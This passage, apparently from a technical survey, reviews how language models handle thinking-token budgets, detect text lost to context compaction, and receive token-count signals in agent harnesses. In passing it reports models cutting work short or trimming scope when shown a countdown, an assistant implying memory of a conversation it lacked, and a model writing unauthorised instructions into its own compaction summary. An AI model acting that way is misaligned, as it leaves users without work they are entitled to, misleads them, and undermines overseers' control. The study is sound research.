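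or zero if that is negative. The factor γ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for longer ones. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a response of 1,500 tokens loses 6% of the length reward, while one of 2,500 loses all of it. Training started with budgets of 6,000 tokens, went down in stages to 2,000, and ended with a mixture.

The share of responses that finished within the budget, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose as follows for the smaller model:

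| Stage of training | Budget 2,000 | Budget 4,000 | Budget 6,000 | Budget 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After budgets of 6,000 only | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| After going down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| After the final mixture | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

The model received reminders at every stage, but after the first stage it still exceeded a 2,000-token budget more than half the time. Training on short budgets then improved the results at all lengths, including 10,000 tokens, a budget not used in training. Part of the improvement probably comes from the model simply writing less, as with the hidden caps.

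A model that was merely terse would stay within a large budget but leave most of it unused, so the share of the budget a model uses is a better guide than how often it stays within the limit. Wen and colleagues found that, among responses that finished within the limit, BudgetThinker used more of its budget than ThinkPrune, a method that trains models to be concise without reminders. ThinkPrune's models often stopped early.

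The gains in accuracy were modest. Across two sets of mathematics problems, BudgetThinker scored 4.2% higher than the original model on average and 5.7% higher than ThinkPrune. On harder competition problems the three were about equal, at 28.9%, 28.9% and 27.8% with a budget of 10,000 tokens. In all these tests the software ended the reasoning at the limit and prompted the model for an answer, so a model that had not finished reasoning could still score.

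To test the reminders' effect, Wen and colleagues trained a version with the same reward but no reminders. The gap between actual length and budget closed more slowly and less steadily during training, and the finished model did worse. This shows that the reminders help, but not how a model trained with them would behave if they were missing or wrong.

In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the reminders to a second model instead. This controller reads each step of the reasoning together with the percentage of the budget that remains. It then writes the opening words of the next step, such as "Wait, let me verify", and the reasoning model continues from there. The controller's training penalises both going over the budget and stopping well short of it with a wrong answer. Because the controller also sees the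 earlier reasoning, its success doesn't show how much it relies on the percentage.

The reasoning model in this system is not given the budget. Xia and colleagues could still trade accuracy against tokens by changing the budget, because the controller steers the reasoning towards checking or concluding. The length of a model's reasoning can therefore be controlled without any awareness on that model's part.

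### Ending the reasoning from outside

Budget forcing, the method that Muennighoff and colleagues recommend in *s1*, enforces the limit without relying on the model to follow it. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software adds the marker that closes it, and the model has to answer with the reasoning it has so far. In Oladri and colleagues' version, a counter runs alongside the model and, at the limit, sets the score of every token except the closing marker to minus infinity, so the model can only produce that marker. Budget forcing can also lengthen the reasoning by blocking the closing marker and adding "Wait".

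Muennighoff and colleagues report 100% control for budget forcing, compared with 40% for limits in the prompt. The 100% follows from the design, which cuts the model off without warning, so it is not evidence that the model can keep to a limit. The effect of budget forcing on accuracy is less certain. It raised the score on a 30-problem competition exam from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning appeared to help mostly because results under tight limits were poor, and that adding "Wait" could make a model switch back and forth between answers.

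Budget forcing helps to show how much accuracy a model loses by not knowing its limit. On graduate-level science questions with a cap of 4,000 tokens, the original Qwen3.5-4B reached the cap 96% of the time. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made it answer at that point, its accuracy rose by 56 percentage points. The model had often reasoned enough to answer but kept going. On competition mathematics, where 4,000 tokens was often too few to solve the problem, the gain was only 9 points.

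Larger models also perform worse under hard caps. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six of them with limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Without a tight limit, Gemini 3 Flash used 4,844 tokens on average and Qwen-3.6-Plus used 18,099. How well a model maintained its performance as the cap fell was more closely related to this natural length than to its accuracy without a cap. This is the expected result if the models reasoned at their usual length until the cap stopped them.

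Developers mostly control how long current commercial models think with hard caps and effort settings. *MathConstraint* (2026) used a cap of 8,000 thinking tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and effort levels for models that offered them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high effort with a cap of 24,000 output tokens. For Claude Opus 5, the cap covered both the reasoning and the answer, so a response that used all its tokens on reasoning contained no answer to score. An effort level is like a request to think briefly or at length, which a model can follow without counting tokens.

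No published test appears to measure how closely the leading closed models keep to a thinking-token limit stated in the prompt. They may not fail as R1 and Qwen3 do, since they could have been trained with such limits, as L1 was.

### Tracking, brevity or a supplied count

One experiment could distinguish most of these cases. Suppose a model has a budget of 2,000 tokens, and halfway through its reasoning the experimenter inserts 500 tokens of harmless text. A model that tracks its length should shorten the rest of its reasoning by about 500 tokens. A model that relies on a style it chose at the start should keep the rest roughly the same length. A model that follows reminders should shorten the rest only if the software counts the inserted text.

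Without that experiment, L1-Exact is the best candidate for tracking, because its output lengths follow the requested number over a wide range and it has no outside counter. But the evidence is limited to small models and a few thousand tokens, and the larger errors outside mathematics suggest that its length control comes partly from learned styles. SelfBudgeter responds less to the requested number, but its predictions are fairly good. The evidence on the models trained under hidden caps shows only that they write briefly.

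BudgetThinker shows that a model can learn to pace its work using a token count it is given. That may be enough for an agent, because the harness already has the exact count, and a model that responds well to it doesn't need to work it out itself.

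## Noticing text that has been removed

A harness often removes earlier text from the context to make room for new text. A model that doesn't detect the removal may break a rule the user gave at the start, or describe events it has no record of. Even an exact count of the tokens in the context doesn't show whether there used to be more.

Most of the evidence comes from an easier task, in which the model compares the complete text with a shortened copy. The leading models of early 2025 often failed at this. In a real conversation the complete text is usually gone, so the model can only look for signs that something is missing.

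### Comparing a document with a shortened copy

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its lines missing, and asked them to list the missing lines. The benchmark has 4,302 such pairs from three domains:

- Poems of 100 to 1,000 lines.
- Sequences of numbers in ascending, descending or random order, with one number per line.
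- GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Only lines that the proposal adds or deletes can be missing.

The prompts averaged about 5,000 tokens, including both versions of the document. A simple program could solve every one of them.

The score, F1, combines two numbers. Precision P is the share of the lines listed by the model that were really missing, and recall R is the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

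F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If 20 lines are missing from a 200-line poem and a model lists 16 lines as missing, 12 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. A model that copied out the whole poem would have perfect recall but an F1 of 0.18.

| F1 score (%) | Average | Pull requests | Poems | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
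| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 30.4 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 29.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

The high scores on numbers may partly reflect sequences in which the gap can be spotted without the original, which is rarely as easy in poems or code. For example, the sequence 117, 125, 129, 133 is evidently missing 121.

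Thinking raised average scores slightly, by 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens per problem, nearly three times the length of the average document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the document as they reasoned to find the gaps. This method would not help a model that no longer has the original text.

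The same models were much better at finding added text than missing text. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into the poems and pull requests, about as often as they had removed lines in the main test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. When lines were missing, their scores ranged from 30.2% to 73.5% on poems and from 29.0% to 35.7% on pull requests. Fu and colleagues report an average drop of 56.9%.

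This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between additions and omissions. A sentence about Harry Potter is out of place in a list of code changes, so a model could find it without comparing the two versions. Inserting lines from another poem by the same poet would have been a fairer control.

### Does attention explain the difficulty?

Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble noticing removed text because of how attention works. An inserted line has keys that a head's query can match, but a missing line has none in the shortened copy. Because the attention weights always sum to 1, a head with a query for the missing line outputs a mixture of whatever else matched best, rather than nothing.

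To test this, they marked each gap with the text "<missing line>", so that the models had something to attend to. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, an average relative gain of 41.9%. Marking the gaps with ten underscores instead helped less, and the average gain across the two markers was 35.7%.

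This result fits the attention account, but other explanations fit it too. A marker also shows the model where each gap is and how many there are, so the model only has to find the line before the gap in the original and copy the line that follows. Markers would help a person comparing two printouts for the same reason.

On pull requests, the three models found marked gaps less reliably than insertions. They scored between 46.8% and 64.9% with the better marker, compared with 86.2% or more on insertions. Since a marker gives the models something to attend to, this suggests that the lack of anything to attend to is not the whole problem.

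A model could also use attention to detect a gap. Suppose the original contains lines A, B and C, and the copy contains only A and C. When the model processes C in the copy, it can attend to C in the original, where the line before it is B. In the copy, the line before it is A, and the mismatch shows that something is missing. This is harder than a single lookup because it takes several steps.

There is direct evidence that attention can represent the absence of a particular word. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) examined features in a model's first attention layer and found some that activate for a certain word only if another word hasn't appeared. In one example, the word "twitter" draws attention away from the usual word and suppresses the feature, so if the feature is active, "twitter" is probably absent. This works only for words the model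 learned to treat this way in training, so it is much more limited than noticing that an arbitrary line has been removed from a poem.

Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that a long gap is easier because the model can copy from the original until it reaches a line that was kept, while scattered gaps make it stop and start repeatedly. The scoring may also contribute, since a model that copied out the whole document would score 67% with half the lines missing, but only 18% with a tenth missing.

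The position of the instructions also mattered. In a variant of the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.8% on poems when the instructions came before the documents and 66.1% when they came after. The causal mask is a plausible reason, because the documents' hidden states can reflect only instructions that come before them. In a long conversation, a question about missing text would normally come after the text, which is the harder arrangement.

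### Newer tests of omissions

All these scores are for models from early 2025 or before. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed the same models at the top. No AbsenceBench scores appear to have been published for the leading models of late 2026, which may do far better. An agent with command-line access could also run a program to compare the two files.

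A more recent study suggests that omissions remain hard to detect when the two texts don't match line by line. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI systems that write up medical consultations, and reports how well language models check the notes against transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the notes had missing content. Rewording the instructions didn't fix this with the amount of reasoning such checkers normally use.

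A two-step procedure helped by turning each possible omission into a question about something present. It first listed the important facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of those without one. A model that had lost its earlier conversation couldn't use this procedure, because it would have no transcript to make the list from.

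### How text leaves the context

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with an example in which a user asks it to fix an error in a file called main.py:

1. The model calls a tool to read the file, and the harness adds the file's contents to the context.
2. The model finds the error on line 42 and changes the file. The harness adds a confirmation.
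3. The model runs the program's tests. Their output is long and takes the context past a threshold, which Codex sets somewhat below the limit of the window.
4. The harness sends the whole history back to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
5. The harness replaces the history with the summary, and the model continues from there.

If the summary leaves out the test results, the model may not fix the problems they revealed. The model may also not know that it has already changed line 42 if the summary omits that edit.

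Compaction is the most common method in coding agents, but harnesses also remove text in simpler ways. Truncation often drops the oldest messages, though one setting in OpenAI's Assistants interface drops messages from the middle. Clearing removes only the output of old tool calls. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how clearing works in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. After each of the model's turns, the harness goes backwards through the history, keeping the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. It replaces older tool output with a short notice, but only if this would free at least 20,000 tokens.

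Some text is removed even from ordinary chats. According to *Context Language Models*, the software that formats conversations for reasoning models often deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns when the user sends a new message. A model's context may therefore contain its previous answers but not the reasoning that led to them.

| Method | What the harness removes | What usually remains in its place |
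|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Whole messages | Nothing |
| Clearing tool results | The output of old tool calls | The tool's name and input, and a notice |
| Compaction | Most or all of the history | A summary and an instruction to continue |
| Deleting old reasoning | Reasoning from earlier turns | The answers that followed it |

Long tasks can involve many compactions. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 per run with a threshold of 160,000 tokens. Each summary is based on the previous summary and what has happened since, so a detail that one summary leaves out can't return in the next unless the agent comes across it again.

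A harness could avoid this by keeping the full history and summarising it from scratch for every request, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

### Different histories, the same summary

There is a limit to what any model can work out from a summary. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give the argument in a few lines. Write H for a full history and S(H) for the text that replaces it. Because compaction discards information, there can be two different histories with the same replacement:

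S(H₁) = S(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

A model that receives only this text performs the same computation for H₁ and H₂, just as it does when one prompt is served under two different context limits. It therefore can't answer correctly in both cases if the right answer depends on something that differs between them.

Such collisions are unavoidable because there are far more possible histories than possible summaries. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000^100,000 histories of 100,000 tokens but only 128,000^1,000 summaries of 1,000 tokens. Most of these texts are gibberish, but sensible histories must also greatly outnumber sensible summaries.

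For example, one user might tell an agent at the start of a session not to change the database, while another user with the same project gives no such instruction. If the summaries of both sessions describe only the work so far, they could be identical. The agent would then have the same evidence in both sessions about whether the user had forbidden anything.

After compaction, the model can tell that there was an earlier history because a summary usually looks like a summary, but it can't tell what has been left out. Clean truncation can hide the fact that anything came earlier, because the remaining messages may be identical to a complete conversation.

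Some answers are still better than others. If a third of the conversations that look like this one are the ends of longer ones, the best answer is that there is about a one-in-three chance that earlier text is missing. A model could learn to give such estimates, but they would be inferences about conversations of this kind, and would be the same whether or not the harness had cut the text.

Tirmazi and colleagues measured how much information Anthropic's compaction service loses. They gave it a context listing 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to answer whether particular items had been on the list. After compaction, the error rate on these questions was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact data structure that records which items are in a set but sometimes wrongly includes others, did much better. The service therefore lost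 much more information than the size of its summary required.

A control experiment confirmed that compaction caused the errors, not difficulty with the questions. The error rate alone doesn't show whether the model would have admitted that it no longer had the list if it had been free to.

### Clues that survive

Removal often leaves evidence, most clearly when the harness inserts a notice. OpenCode replaces old tool output with "[Old tool result content cleared]" but keeps the name of the tool and the input the model gave it. The model can then tell that it once read a certain file, and can read it again. The AbsenceBench results suggest that such markers are useful, since models were much better at identifying missing text when the gaps were marked.

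Models that manage their own context leave similar notes. One model in *Context Language Models* replaced old search results with lines such as "Searched: … No relevant results." The model can see the original text when it writes the note, but on later turns it has only the note and can't check it against the original.

A general notice that text has been removed doesn't show which details are gone. Salle and colleagues tested this with ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. Three rules appear only in the first message: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. After compaction, these rules remain in the context only if the summary repeats them. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

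In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent is least likely to find these instructions elsewhere, because the program it is building contains evidence of what the user wants but not of what the user has forbidden.

An agent may therefore lose a lot of text without performing much worse. On Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The models' work was saved on disk, where they could reread it. Good performance after compaction is weak evidence that an agent knows what it has lost.

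Making the full history available didn't help either. In one version of the experiment, the harness saved the whole context to a file before each compaction and the summary included the file's location, but none of the models did clearly better than with ordinary summaries. On a paper-replication benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, though based on only three papers with two runs each. One possible reason is that an agent searches the file only if it suspects something is missing, and a summary that omits a rule gives it no reason to look for that rule.

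When the harness removes text without leaving a notice, the only clue may be a reference to the missing text, as when a user writes "use the second option" and no options appear in the conversation. Language models can miss such clues. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a medical note from which a critical examination finding was deleted, although the doctor's conclusion still referred to it. None of the checking methods in the study flagged the note. The remaining reference may even have made the omission harder to catch, because a checker searching for the finding would find it mentioned in the conclusion.

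### Traces in stored hidden states

The argument about identical summaries assumes that the text is the model's only input, which isn't always true. To avoid repeating work, serving software keeps a KV cache, which stores the keys and values that the attention layers have computed for each token. These keys and values are calculated from hidden states, which depend on all the earlier text.

Normally, removing text from the middle of the context leaves no trace of it. If the context consists of passages A, B and C, and the harness replaces B with a shorter passage B′, the server keeps the stored values for A and recomputes everything after it. The new values for C then depend on A and B′, not on B.

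Suffix Cache Reuse, which Shao and colleagues introduce in *Context Language Models*, saves computing time by keeping the old values for C:

1. The server compares the new prompt with the previous one and finds the passages that survived the edit.
2. It keeps the stored keys and values for those passages, including C.
3. It rotates the keys to match their new positions, as RoPE requires.
4. It computes new values only for B′ and for any text added at the end.

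The model computed the keys and values for C while B was still in the context, so they can contain information about B. Those in the first layer contain none, because they depend only on each token and its position. From the second layer onwards, they can also depend on B through the outputs of earlier layers.

As a result, two contexts with the same text can have different stored values. If one history contained B₁ and another contained B₂, and the harness replaced both with B′, the text would be identical but the stored values for C could differ. The model's predictions could then differ too, which would mean the deleted text was still affecting the output.

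The traces can be stronger in models that mix two kinds of attention. In Qwen3.6-27B, 48 of the 64 layers use linear attention, which keeps a running state of fixed size instead of separate keys and values for each token. For these layers, Suffix Cache Reuse continues from the state computed before the edit, which already includes B's influence, so the edit removes none of that influence.

Shao and colleagues found that this method reduced the server's computation by 35% on a set of research questions without lowering accuracy. This suggests that the leftover traces did little harm, but not that the model used them. They also describe Memento, an earlier system that deletes finished blocks of reasoning but keeps the stored values of each block's summary. Its developers found that those values retained useful information from the deleted reasoning.

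KVMEM, Chai and colleagues' system, also reuses stored values. It moves old parts of the history out of the graphics processor's memory and brings back those that seem relevant to the current step. Each returning block was computed with earlier blocks present, and some of those may now be absent. On a long software benchmark, the system achieved a success rate of 48.4%, compared with 43.8% for compaction. The gain could come entirely from having the original passages back rather than from traces of the missing ones.

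Both systems adjust the position encoding so that the remaining passages occupy consecutive positions. Otherwise, a jump in position might have indicated that text was missing. However, the reused values could still reflect how much text preceded a passage before the edit. If a model estimated its context position from its hidden states, these values might cause it to overestimate the current length of the context.

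None of this shows that a model can report that text has been deleted. The traces might affect its choice of words without the model being able to report them when asked, just as a probe can find position information in hidden states even when the model doesn't use it. Learning to report such traces would also rarely be useful, since servers normally recompute the stored values after an edit.

An experiment could test whether a model can use its internal state to identify removed text, and it would be cleaner than most tests of self-report. The experimenter would put one of two passages in the context, delete it, keep the remaining text and its stored values, and ask the model which passage had been there. The control would recompute all the values from the remaining text. Since the visible text would be the same in every condition, a model that did better with the old values would have to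 be using its internal state. No published study appears to have tried this.

### Playing along with a missing conversation

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they ask models whether earlier text has been dropped from their conversation and check the answers against the harness's records. It is therefore unknown how often, if ever, models invent a history they can't see or wrongly claim that text is missing from a complete conversation.

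The nearest evidence comes from *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, in which O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 real English-language conversations involving Python code for signs that users expected something the assistant couldn't do. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. In eight of them, the user seemed to assume that the assistant had access to previous sessions, which it did not.

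In one of these, the user explained that their laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics. The model had no record of that conversation, but it replied, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" It didn't invent any details, but the reply implied that it could continue the earlier conversation.

Other replies were more accurate. When a user asked the model to repeat an earlier system message, it said it didn't retain information between interactions and asked the user to provide the message again. Another user asked whether it could remember their last conversation, and it indicated that it couldn't. In a third case, the user asked it to redo "the previous programming problem", and it asked for more detail without mentioning that it had no record of the problem.

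These cases show that both kinds of reply occur, but eight conversations are too few to estimate how often. O'Brien and colleagues found that the assistant openly stated a limitation at least once in 30.7% of all 450 conversations where the user had some mistaken expectation. Among the more common mistakes, these statements were rarest where the assistant could easily pretend. They appeared in 62.9% of conversations where the user wanted an image or other non-text output, but only 25.3% of those where the user expected internet access. A model can also easily pretend to remember a forgotten conversation, since the user supplies the topic and the model only has to agree.

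A model can accurately deny having access to an earlier conversation without having examined its context. Chatbots are often described as treating each interaction separately, and a model could have learned to say this whenever a user mentions an earlier conversation. To test for this, one could ask about an earlier message that is still in the context. A model that denied having access to it would be repeating a learned phrase.

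A test of whether a model notices missing text needs both complete and shortened conversations. A model that always warned that earlier messages might be missing would catch every truncation, but its warnings would carry no information. The test should therefore measure how much more often the model gives the warning when text is missing than when the conversation is complete.

Compaction can also introduce invented history. In the diagnostic tests from *Context Language Models*, GPT-5.4 had to keep track of information that exceeded its 32,000-token limit, including the state of a large Sudoku board as a user made moves. The summaries sometimes lost information or contained wrong details. Shao and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report about a model that wrote unauthorised instructions into its own summary, which then affected its behaviour. After compaction, an invented instruction appears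 in the summary alongside the real ones, and the model no longer has the original text to check it against.

### Training models to continue from summaries

Developers have started to train models for work that spans several context windows. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, says that training included compaction for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Cursor's coding model, Composer. Salle and colleagues write that Cursor has Composer summarise its own work during reinforcement learning, so the model practises writing summaries and continuing from them.

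One way to do this is to split each practice run wherever the context changes, and train on every part using the result of the whole run. If the agent completes the task, the summary it wrote halfway through gets some of the credit. Shao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on research tasks. With ordinary summaries, its accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 34.7% to 42.1%.

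Such training rewards summaries that help the agent finish its task and actions that work well after a summary. It doesn't directly reward the agent for recognising what a summary has left out. An agent might learn to check its files after every compaction, whether or not anything important was missing. Or it might learn to treat every summary as complete, if that usually worked in training. The published results don't show which of these happens, or how GPT-5.1-Codex-Max answers questions about deleted text.

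Training can teach a model to act on missing text when there is a visible clue. Sandlund trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle long documents by dividing them among copies of itself, each with a context limit of 8,000 tokens. This can split a record, leaving a copy with only the first part. In the training examples, the copy responsible for that record reads another 200 tokens at a time until the record is complete.

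At lengths of 80,000 and 320,000 tokens, the trained model scored about as well on one long-document benchmark as GPT-5.4 did with the whole document in its context. These scores don't show how reliably the trained model spotted incomplete records. Spotting such records is also much easier than noticing a missing conversation, because a record that stops halfway looks incomplete and the model has a tool that can fetch the rest.

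## Telling agent models how many tokens remain

The software that serves a model has the exact token count of each request and the context window's limit, so it can write both numbers into the context as a token-budget signal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built such signals for their agents, but neither gives one to its newest models by default. Anthropic also advises developers to hide the count from one model because seeing it can make that model stop early.

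### Context awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic introduced its signal with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. Its announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, calls the feature "built-in context awareness". The model gets its figures from text that Anthropic's servers add to the context, although the phrase suggests an inner sense.

Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, a documentation page from the following month, gives the format. A tag at the start of the conversation contains the total number of tokens, such as 200000. After each tool call, the model receives a line like "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Images count towards the total. Developers don't have to switch anything on.

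Here is how a session might go, assuming that each update includes the tool result it follows:

| Event | Tokens used | Truly remaining | Latest figure given to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a bug fix | 15,000 | 185,000 | The limit only |
| The model writes 2,000 tokens and opens an 18,000-token file | 35,000 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| The model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and code | 44,000 | 156,000 | 165,000 |
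| The model runs tests, which return 6,000 tokens | 50,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

In the third row, the figure is 9,000 tokens out of date, which hardly matters to an agent that calls tools every few minutes. But in a long chat without tool calls, the model gets the limit but no updates, so it has to estimate how much it has used.

Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude to use this information to keep working until the end of a task, and compared a model without it to a cooking-show contestant without a clock. It told developers to expect the most benefit in long agent sessions and in work that spans several windows. The announcement included no measurement of that benefit. Its headline figures, including a 39% improvement on a search evaluation, came from tests of two other features, which clear old tool results and save notes to files.

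### Which Claude models receive the count

By June 2026, Anthropic had added Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a stated budget of one million tokens, to its documentation's list of models that receive token-budget tags. In October, the list also included Claude Sonnet 5. In late November, Anthropic named only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and added, "No other model receives these tags." The company didn't explain on the page whether it had withdrawn the tags from the other two models or was correcting an error. It had already deprecated Sonnet 4.5 by October.

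Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that lets developers set a token budget for a whole task. It works with most recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developer chooses a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives a countdown as it reasons, calls tools and reads the results. The budget is advisory, so the model can exceed it. The model reasons less as the countdown falls.

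A task budget measures something different from remaining context. In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems:

1. The agent writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a tool call, which leaves 95,000.
2. The tool returns 2,800 tokens and the agent writes 4,000 more, which leaves 88,200.
3. A second tool returns 1,200 tokens and the agent writes a 6,000-token report, which leaves 81,000.

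The developer's software resends the whole history with each request, but the countdown includes each token only once. The model's window might hold a million tokens, so an agent could use up its task budget with about 90% of the window still free. Compaction widens the gap between the two, because when Anthropic's servers replace the history with a summary in the middle of a task, most of the window becomes free again but the task budget doesn't go back up.

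### Meters for users and meters for models

Many harnesses show token use to the user, but the model can't necessarily read it. Docker's *Budget* describes an agent program that displays usage live and stops the run when usage exceeds a limit. Neither function requires the model to know about the budget.

Claude Code's status line is another meter that shows the user how full the context window is. In *context-awareness*, the developer hesreallyhim describes a plugin that copies this percentage into the text that the model reads. A typical message contains the share of the window used, the average share used by each tool call, and an estimate of how many calls remain. With 32% of the window used and an average of 0.38% per call, the estimate is about 179 calls. When the window is less than a quarter full, the plugin sends its short update only after every tenth tool call, because the update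 uses tokens. Above 70%, it sends one after every call.

Anthropic's task budgets reverse the usual arrangement. According to an earlier version of *Task budgets*, only the model receives the countdown, and developers have to add up the tokens themselves to know how many remain.

OpenAI's Codex has an experimental mode that tells the model how much context remains. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.153.0*, dates the mode to the release of 3 September 2026 and says it includes a statement of remaining capacity with each call to the model, notes about earlier work, and a tool the model can use to start a fresh context window. The mode is off by default and works only with some paid ChatGPT accounts. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, instead describes the token budget as Codex keeping the context within a controlled size, which wouldn't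 necessarily involve telling the model anything.

Codex also has a token budget for a whole session. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* that the main agent and its sub-agents share this budget, and that the operator can set thresholds for reminders. Sub-agents can use up tokens while the main agent writes nothing, so the main agent couldn't tell how much is left even from a perfect internal count of its own context.

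Passing a budget setting to an agent doesn't guarantee that the model receives a count of the tokens that remain. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, from the documentation of a program that coordinates several agents, describes an option to send Anthropic's task-budget setting to every Claude Code process, although Anthropic doesn't support task budgets in Claude Code. The program also records how much budget is left when an agent finishes. The documentation treats a small remainder as proof that the agent is using the countdown, but an agent that ignored the countdown and happened to need most of its budget would leave the same remainder.

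### When the number is wrong

A harness can count tokens correctly and subtract them from the wrong limit. GPT-5.6 Sol has a nominal window of one million tokens, but Codex allows it much less. Vaughan (2026), in *The Context Window Gap*, reports that the usable amount was 353,400 tokens until 13 July 2026, when it dropped without notice to 258,400. For an agent that had used 240,000 tokens, the remaining context would be:

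| Limit used in the calculation | Tokens remaining |
|---|---|
| Advertised window | 760,000 |
| Codex before 13 July | 113,400 |
| Codex from 13 July | 18,400 |

A later release of Codex corrected the limit stored in the software. Until then, any meter that relied on the stored value would have read 95,000 tokens too high.

The limit can also depend on where someone uses the model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in the chat application, half of what developers get when they call the model directly. A prompt that states a fixed window size for one product could therefore be wrong in another.

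Compaction adds a second limit. In a sample configuration file for Codex, OpenAI shows a window of 128,000 tokens with automatic compaction at 64,000. An agent that had used 60,000 tokens would have 68,000 left in the window, but only 4,000 before the harness replaced its history. The distance to compaction matters more if the agent needs to save its notes first. The plugin for Claude Code accounts for this by using a percentage that reaches 100% at the point of compaction. Its estimate of remaining tool calls is briefly wrong after compaction, because the percentage has dropped but the average usage per call has not yet adjusted.

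Developers can also cause errors by keeping the count themselves. Anthropic's servers already subtract the history in each request from the task budget. If the developer in the security example resent the full history and also lowered the starting figure to 88,200, the servers would subtract the same 11,800 tokens again, and the model would see a remaining budget of about 76,400. Anthropic warns that this makes Claude finish earlier than the budget requires.

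### When the number is right and the agent stops anyway

A model can't tell from an accurate count of its remaining tokens whether running out would end the session or only trigger compaction. The line that Anthropic adds after tool calls is the same in both cases.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling Claude about automatic compaction, since Claude may otherwise try to wrap up its work as the limit approaches. The suggested prompt tells the model that it can continue indefinitely, and that it should save its progress and never stop early because of the token budget. Anthropic had given the same advice in its guide to the Claude 4 models, so the problem appeared at about the same time as Claude began to be told how many tokens remain.

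Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which covers a later model, warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the count where possible, or else adding a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining."

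The warning is good evidence that the signal can cause the behaviour it was meant to prevent, since Anthropic can observe far more sessions than an outside developer. However, Anthropic gives no rates and describes the cases as rare. Because the reassurance is a fixed sentence, it stays in the prompt even when the window is nearly full, and the model then has two conflicting statements about its remaining context.

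Stopping early is sometimes reasonable. Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result if the task budget is plainly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. Developers can mistake a refusal for a problem with the request, so Anthropic suggests raising the budget before changing anything else.

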